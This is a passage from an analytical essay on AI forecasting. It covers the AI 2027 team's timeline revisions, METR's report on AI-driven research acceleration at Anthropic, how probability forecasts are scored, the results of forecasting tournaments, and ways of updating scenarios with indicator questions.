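The team moved its dates later during 2025. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, said the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Lifland's median for automated coding was in the early 2030s, but Kokotajlo's was 2029. AI Futures Project found the coverage confusing and published a post in January 2026 to correct what it called common misunderstandings.

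Kokotajlo's medians then moved earlier at every update. They concern three different milestones, so only dates for the same one are comparable.

| When he gave it | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2028 |
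| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their date for AC about two years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026. They had promised to update in both directions, and they did. Forecasts that respond to evidence are more useful than ones that don't, but anyone who had planned around one of these dates would have had to revise the plan within a few months.

### Was AI 2027 postponed?

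Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, treated the later dates as an admission of failure. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that American policy and much of the economy rested on a fantasy about imminent AGI. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was also angry at having been misled. Marcus called stories like AI 2027 practically marketing material for companies such as OpenAI, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is close.

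Marcus had criticised the scenario when it came out because he thought its arguments for superhuman AI arriving so soon were thin. He also granted that events could conceivably follow the story exactly, but thought it vastly more likely that they wouldn't. That second point is true of any detailed scenario and has little to do with how soon AGI will arrive.

In response to the claim of a postponement, Kokotajlo said that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now a bit longer still. The year 2027 was their most likely single year, not their median. The caveat dates from the scenario's release, which Astral Codex Ten announced with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Still, they had put 2027 in the title and called the story their best guess, so many readers understandably took it for the expected date.

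The reply also makes the scenario harder to refute, because even the most likely year can have a low probability. The median forecasts and the pace multiplier are better tests. Marcus had a point on both in early 2026, since progress was slower than in the scenario and the medians had moved later.

Marcus's argument from the postponement has since lost most of its force, because it relied on Kokotajlo and his colleagues changing their minds. Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. But in November 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. By Marcus's reasoning, their return to shorter timelines should count as evidence for them.

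Marcus also predicted that AGI would not come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He stated this as a fact, without a probability. AGI hadn't clearly arrived by November 2026, so he could still be right. But someone who calls a forecast for 2027 a fantasy needs a good reason to expect slow progress, and the authors' change of date wasn't one.

### METR's report from inside Anthropic

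The main reason for the team's November dates was a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and studying internal data, including results from models the company hadn't released.

METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence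 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from expanding its computing power for training more quickly. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. In informal polls, staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest model. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because making employees 12 times as productive doesn't speed up the whole company by that much.

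METR acknowledged several weaknesses in the comparison. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much AI has improved at other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR used, the 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.5-fold. METR also thought its estimate could prove too low for future progress if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

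The evidence for acceleration also depends on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi accepts that public models alone could instead suggest one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

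Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

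Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That may be true, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, as he acknowledged.

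Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Other critics doubted that METR could act as a check on a company that decides how much access METR gets. METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

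The redactions weaken some of METR's conclusions more than others. METR was still able to publish the estimated growth in the index with a confidence interval. It also reported seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A forecast for 2027 depends heavily on the conclusion about bottlenecks. METR had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

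### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimating that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A 1.9-fold pace is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7 figure. Applying the same 80% to METR's full range gives about 1.2 to 2.6.

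They calculated that a 1.7-fold acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario was 19 months old, so the pace multiplier for this quantity would be 24/19, or about 1.3x. In February, uplift had been one of the items furthest behind the scenario. AI may have sped up research a lot in between, but the two grades also use different measures. One is based on estimates of how AI helps software research, and the other on an index of what Anthropic's models can do.

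If AI speeds up only software research, that research has to speed up by more than 1.7 times to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. For example, if half of normal progress comes from better software and half from more computing power, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast. AI 2027 projected that software research would be going 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026.

All the authors now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress, though Lifland's median had earlier been about 2030. They compared several ways of estimating the arrival date.

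| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its R&D Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
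| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods agree more closely than independent evidence would, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's reports about itself. If progress at Anthropic was unusually fast, or the index overstated it, most of the dates would be too early. The team's Davidson estimate also assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

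The earliest date is the median from only those runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Very few runs met that condition. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the fastest progress, the chance of an acceleration that large was less than 4%. The runs that met it tend to have unusual settings. Also requiring the acceleration to have been only 1.2-fold in May moved the date later.

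Filtering makes sense if the model is right and the world is one of its rare cases. But the model could be wrong, and its rare cases may then be a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had reported that better modelling and evidence made it somewhat more confident in its dates.

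METR's measurement could be wrong as well. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to an acceleration this large, and thinks METR would detect it 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also mistakenly report one in 10% of the cases where it wasn't real, the forecaster should raise the probability only to 25% after seeing METR's report. If METR made that mistake in just 2% of those cases, the probability would rise to about 63%. The size of the update therefore depends on how much the forecaster trusts METR's estimate, and they can't see the best evidence for it.

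A forecaster who had started above 4% would need less evidence to be convinced. METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi wasn't surprised, because AI companies had been describing rapid internal progress for months. But figures Naam had collected from OpenAI and Google on everyday research work suggested slower progress than in AI 2027.

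Even people who accept METR's estimate disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the move towards earlier dates but put the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He also warned against any plan that fails if the crucial events come after 2027.

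## How accurate probability forecasts of AI have been

Zvi gives SAR a somewhat less than even chance of arriving in 2027. Nothing that happens that year can prove this forecast right or wrong, because it allows for either outcome. Researchers can test probabilities only by comparing many of them with what happened.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, Dana gives an 80% chance that an AI system will reach the gold-medal standard and Hugo gives 60%. An AI does reach it, so Dana scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Hugo scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If no AI had reached it, Dana would have scored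 0.64 and Hugo 0.36.

A forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, so anyone with a worse average would have done better by doing the same. Some researchers add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score. Mellers and colleagues did this in the intelligence tournament, so answering 50% on a yes-or-no question there would have scored 0.5.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has probability q but states p can expect a score of:

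q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

The Brier score is less useful for rare events. If something happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, although the second forecaster's probability was a hundred times lower. Their logarithmic scores, −ln p, are 4.6 and 9.2. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, suggest the logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophes because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss something that then happens.

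Researchers can score a forecast of a quantity by breaking it into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a test result will exceed 50%, 60% or 70%, and adding up the Brier scores. The same method works for dates. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, and it arrives in 2029, the three scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04. A simpler check is to count how often results fall inside forecasters' 80% intervals.

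### The forecasts nobody can score

No current forecast of AGI's arrival has resolved. Past single-date predictions, such as Moravec's 2010, have expired, but most of a distribution that runs to 2050 or beyond can't be scored yet. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.01 for that year, and someone who gave it 1% gets 0.0001. Both scores are good, and the difference between them is almost no evidence of who is right about 2040.

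AGI's arrival would provide only limited evidence about which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 20% chance by 2030, another gives 60%, and it arrives in 2029. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put 75% on the second forecaster having the better view of AI. That is a meaningful update, but it rests on a single event and comes too late for anyone who wanted to know beforehand whose advice to follow. The available record therefore consists of forecasts on nearer-term questions, mostly about test scores.

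### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The largest comparison of experts with skilled general forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had forecast unusually accurately in earlier tournaments, and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuading each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

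Four of those questions were about AI's performance on tests. MATH has problems from mathematics contests, MMLU has multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the results.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
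|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the IMO by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off, by an amount that depends on the scoring rule. For the IMO question, the Brier scores would look similar, at 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, but the logarithmic scores would be 2.5 and 3.8. In 2025 every AI system failed to solve the contest's hardest problem, but *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several got full marks in July 2026, so the gold medal was not a fluke.

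People underestimated how fast language models would improve. That one mistake would have made all four forecasts inaccurate, so these misses shouldn't count as four separate failures. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference, so the four misses don't show that experts forecast better in general.

AI experts expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did and were less wrong, but some of that advantage may come from optimism about their subject rather than knowledge of it. Climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about technology in their own field, and their forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from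 the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

The tournament's participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among participants. But individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but it didn't beat the extended trend either. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly. Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate for AI test scores, which were rising fast.

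The choice of baseline also matters in judging AI systems that make forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one AI system now ranks above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. *The copier line* objects that entrants receive the current market price along with the question, so they can do well by copying the price. Of the entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat it.

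### One surprising result

Much of the error in the 2022 forecasts is due to one AI system, Google's Minerva. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting company. Its forecasters expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, because Minerva had just raised the record from about 7%.

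The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament made their first forecasts at around the same time. They gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. AI had already reached 50% by then or was about to. They raised their forecasts after learning of Minerva, but even the later ones were too low.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares the forecasts he registered in July 2022 with those of Metaculus users. The best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Both were close to the middle of what he expected. The Metaculus forecasts were slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but gave almost no probability to the MMLU score that GPT-4 reached, though one participant said the site had limited how wide a distribution they could enter.

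Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts, which few forecasters do. He had correctly expected larger models to be the main cause of rising MMLU scores. For MATH, he identified most sources of improvement but forgot that larger models also train on more data. As he says, two questions are too few to establish his skill, but a forecast is more reassuring when the reasoning behind it was also roughly right.

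The score depended on the rules of Steinhardt's question, which excluded systems that used a calculator or trained on disallowed data. In a paper that appeared shortly after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a tool for running code. Someone who had predicted 80% could reasonably attribute the miss to the rules if they cared about what AI could do with ordinary software.

### Forecasting 2025

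Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year in AI. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had a few years' experience in AI or none. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

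Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between 111 and 149 gave a usable one. The last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
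| Cybench, tasks from security contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five AI tests, the intervals contained the result about 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. Carlini's readers answered similar questions at about the same time, but their ranges were far too narrow. The people who chose to add an interval to this survey may have been more careful than the rest.

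The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors nearly cancelled out in the combined median.

Forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly to about 90%, the point at which they thought no solvable problems would remain. On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

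Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few for a fair test, and forecasters had to predict a company's judgement as well as its technology. OpenAI also dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score the forecasts for it.

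### LEAP so far

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, fixes some weaknesses of older surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that panellists see written resolution criteria and past data before they answer, and that the institute pays them partly for accuracy, measured by proper scoring rules. LEAP launched only in June 2025, so few of its questions have resolved, but two of its forecasts already look too low.

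In late 2025 the panel's median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI.

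A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved problems, and the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two. The leading models had previously solved one problem each and three different problems between them. The advance from three problems to five is much smaller than it looks in percentages. The experts' forecast was still too low, but one or two lucky solutions could account for much of the error.

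In the second forecast, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon, on METR's measure, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

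METR's November result was about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, then the 80% horizon is now about ten hours, three times what the panel expected. That would exceed eight hours, which the median superforecaster expected in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. This estimate is rough, and METR has changed its tasks since the panel answered, so the official result could be lower.

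### Essays before laundry

AI Impacts has asked researchers about specific tasks since 2016, so its surveys are the longest record of task forecasts. The 2016 respondents expected that by about 2026 AI would write high-school essays that earned good marks, and chatbots could do this by early 2023. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020, and in 2019 an AI beat leading professionals at six-player poker. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots still couldn't do this then.

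These examples fit a common view that AI advances faster with language than with physical work. But AI Impacts had not written detailed rules for deciding when AI could do each task, so anyone who compiles such a list has to make that judgment themselves, and can easily choose examples that suit an argument. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* makes the same criticism of older surveys in general.

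Individual forecasters have the same difficulty. One criterion in *Hurtling through 2026* requires AI to write a text adventure, with ten hours of play, that the forecaster considers as good as an admired existing game. Only the forecaster can resolve it. The forecaster asked two AI models whether AI had managed this, and both answered that it hadn't yet.

### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

On tests of AI's abilities, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. Hypermind's forecasts were far too low in 2022, as were those of both groups in the persuasion tournament, and the forecasts of LEAP's experts seem too low as well. The 2025 survey is the main exception. Its respondents' forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified and very close on the other two. These respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, so their accuracy about 2025 doesn't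 show that forecasters in general have learned from past errors.

Revenue gives stronger evidence of underestimation, because even those enthusiasts expected only about half of what the companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion in annualised revenue, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. That is still far below the actual result of $30.4 billion, a 4.8-fold increase.

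Forecasts of adoption are much harder to assess. LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The survey gave a starting level of 2%, but the economists behind that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Reaching 18% would require ninefold growth from 2%, but only a little over fourfold growth from the middle of the revised range. Because the present level is uncertain by about a factor of four, the forecast can look good or bad depending on who measures the result.

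In the clearest comparison for productivity, by contrast, forecasts were too optimistic. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, experienced software developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. METR has since found modest speedups, so the slowdown doesn't describe AI today. Still, the developers were wrong about their own work over a few weeks. The 2025 survey's respondents also expected three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

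| Type of question | Usual error | How much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's test scores | Too low, apart from enthusiasts forecasting 2025 | Several surveys, with about a dozen questions |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low | One year |
| Adoption | Unknown | Hardly any resolved questions |
| Productivity | Too high | One trial, with early-2025 tools |
| Public concern | Too high | One question |

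The claim is therefore too broad. Raising every AI forecast would have improved most forecasts of test scores but made the one about developers' productivity worse. An individual forecaster can also err in both directions. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the 2025 survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue, the opposite of what people usually expect. A month after making her forecasts for 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she thought her software engineering forecasts were already much too low.

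Early results also exaggerate how often forecasts are too low. If a panel predicts that AI will reach some level by 2030, reviewers can tell that the forecast was too low as soon as AI passes that level, but they can't tell that it was too high until 2030. Suppose a panel makes 100 such forecasts, of which 50 are too low and 50 too high. By late 2026, AI might have passed 20 of the levels that were too low, so the settled forecasts would include 20 underestimates and no overestimates. Both LEAP results are early underestimates of this kind. The persuasion tournament's test questions and the 2025 survey are better evidence because they had fixed deadlines that have passed.

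### From next year to 2050

Most AGI forecasts concern more distant events than any of these questions did. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters are hard to distinguish from random guessers when predicting three to five years ahead. LEAP's median dates for AGI are more than 20 years away.

A small error in the assumed growth rate can make a forecast much less accurate the further ahead it extends. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI's time horizon doubles every four months when it really doubles every five. After one year the forecast is about 50% too high, which many people would call good. After five years it is eight times too high, and after ten years 64 times.

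This error affects forecasts of dates less than forecasts of levels. If a milestone is 15 doublings away, the same forecaster expects it after five years, but it arrives after six and a quarter. Forecasting dates has this advantage only while the trend lasts and if the forecaster has picked the right threshold. Over two decades, a war, a new method of training AI or a shortage of chips could matter much more than the growth rate.

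The tournaments that made superforecasters famous weren't designed to test forecasts of extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues explain this in a reply to Nassim Taleb and others, who had accused them of pretending to measure the risk of such events. The organisers picked questions that would resolve soon, about events that seemed 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 of these questions, Tetlock's team had Brier scores, a measure of forecast error, that were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. Tetlock and colleagues expect their methods to help less as events become rarer. They say nobody knows how rare events must be before the methods stop helping, because nobody has tested them on extreme risks.

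Defenders of probability forecasts reasonably argue that the lack of proven long-range skill is no reason to trust an unstated guess over a stated one. A government can't prepare fully for every disaster that someone can imagine, so it must decide which are plausible enough to spend money on. That decision is a judgement of probability even if nobody writes down a number. If forecasters become less accurate as they look further ahead, so do officials and scenario writers.

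Forecasting skill may also last longer on some subjects. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Building a bomb takes years of visible work, which specialists can follow. Chip factories and power stations also take years of visible work, so forecasts of AI's computing power may stay accurate further ahead than forecasts of when researchers will have a new idea.

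Nobody has shown that people who forecast AI well in the short run also forecast the long run better. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how much risk they saw by 2100, so consulting only the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have narrowed the disagreement. Short-run skill may still carry over, but nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100. Many of the 38 short-run questions also had nothing to do with AI, so they may have measured the wrong skill.

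The 2025 survey is closer to the subject and had a similar result. People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate at forecasting AI test scores. Epoch AI suggests that one possible reason is that people can agree on how fast scores will rise but disagree on how well the scores measure AI's ability to replace human workers. If so, a planner couldn't use even perfect forecasts of test scores to decide which group to believe about AGI. Forecasting questions about revenue, working hours and the automation of research would better distinguish the two groups.

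The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts over a somewhat longer period. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If AGI arrives within a few years, it will be within the period over which forecasters have shown some skill, although both groups would have rated it very unlikely.

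### Scores and pace multipliers

Comparing these results with AI 2027's pace multiplier of about 0.65x for 2025 doesn't show which method did better, because a pace multiplier doesn't measure how confident the authors were in their dates. If a scenario places an event 12 months ahead and it happens after 18, the multiplier is about 0.67x however confident the authors were.

Two forecasters might each give the same event a 50% chance within 12 months. Their medians match the scenario's date, so both also have a pace multiplier of 0.67x. But one gives the event a 90% chance within 15 months and the other 55%. After 15 months it hasn't happened, so the first gets a Brier score of 0.81 on that question and the second 0.30, even though their pace multipliers are the same. A Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster expected events too early or too late, and it depends heavily on how hard the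 questions were.

The forecasts were also based on different information and had different deadlines. AI 2027 came closer on revenue than the survey, but it was published several months after the survey's respondents answered, and it predicted revenue for one company instead of three. For a fair comparison, scenario authors and forecasters would have to give probabilities for the same events on the same day and be scored with the same rule.

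## Ways to combine scenarios and probabilities

A pace multiplier is the simplest way to combine the two methods, because it keeps a scenario's story and uses measurements to correct its speed. It helps only while events follow that story. A planner with several scenarios also needs to know which one, if any, is under way. Researchers have proposed three ways to find out: question clusters, integrated strategic forecasting and conditional trees. All three rely on indicator questions, which are precise questions about the near future whose answers change how likely each scenario seems.

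### Question clusters

In 2020 Scoblic and Tetlock argued that forecasts have the opposite problem to scenarios, because they give policymakers too narrow a view of the future. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a clash with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year. But a policymaker wants to know how much China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, and that question is too vague to pass the clairvoyance test.

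One way to combine scenarios and probabilities is to attach a cluster of forecasting questions to each scenario. Planners write several questions that will resolve within a few years and whose answers depend on whether that scenario is emerging. Forecasters give each question a probability and revise it as news arrives. If the forecasts in a cluster all move toward the outcomes expected under its scenario, planners give that scenario more weight. As questions resolve, planners update the scenarios and write new questions.

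Scoblic and Tetlock's example uses RAND's four futures for China. One question in their cluster for "triumphant China" is whether China will control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020. The others are whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023 and when its global television network will have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. If forecasters raised their estimate of the chance that China would control the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know immediately, but that change alone shouldn't settle whether China will be triumphant. The three questions cover military, economic and cultural power, so planners are less likely to be misled by a single unimportant event.

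American intelligence analysts have used a similar method since the early 1960s, when they listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might come before an attack by the Soviet Union or China. Scoblic and Tetlock think clusters of questions improve on such lists. An analyst who already expects an attack may count any exercise as a large manoeuvre, but can't if the question specifies how many troops must take part. Forecasts can also provide a warning before the troops move.

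The question about China's growth shows how hard it is to choose good indicators. Growth above 10% would have been strong evidence for a triumphant China, but it was probably unlikely even in that scenario. Planners would therefore have learned very little from a "no," which was the most likely answer.

### Updating three scenarios

To see how an indicator changes a forecast, suppose that at the start of 2027 a planner has three scenarios for AI progress and wants to know whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2030. The indicator is whether AI agents will complete, without help, at least half of a fixed set of month-long software projects by the end of 2027. All the numbers are invented.

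| | Fast progress | Steady progress | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of the milestone in that scenario | 85% | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of the indicator in that scenario | 80% | 30% | 10% |

The overall chance of the milestone is the average of the three chances, weighted by the probability of each scenario:

0.2 × 85% + 0.5 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 33.5%

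The planner can picture 100 possible futures. Progress is fast in 20 of them, and agents complete the projects in 16 of those. They also complete them in 15 of the 50 futures with steady progress and 3 of the 30 with stalled progress, for a total of 34. If agents do complete the projects, the real future must be one of those 34, so the probability of fast progress rises to 16/34, or 47%. The probability of steady progress falls to 44%, and that of stalled progress falls to 9%. Applying the same milestone chances to these new weights gives 54%.

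If agents fail, 66 futures remain, and only 4 of them are fast. The probabilities become 6%, 53% and 41%, and the chance of the milestone falls to 23%.

A different indicator might be whether any of the three largest AI companies replaces its chief executive by the end of 2027. Suppose the planner gives this a 40% chance if progress is fast, 35% if it is steady and 30% if it stalls.

| | Fast | Steady | Stalled | Milestone by 2030 |
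|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either indicator | 20% | 50% | 30% | 33.5% |
| Agents complete the projects | 47% | 44% | 9% | 54% |
| Agents don't complete them | 6% | 53% | 41% | 23% |
| A company replaces its chief executive | 23% | 51% | 26% | 36% |
| No company does | 18% | 50% | 32% | 32% |

A change of chief executive would get far more news coverage than a test of software agents, but it would hardly change the forecast. The planner thinks agents are eight times as likely to complete the projects if progress is fast as if it stalls, while a change of chief executive is only 1.3 times as likely.

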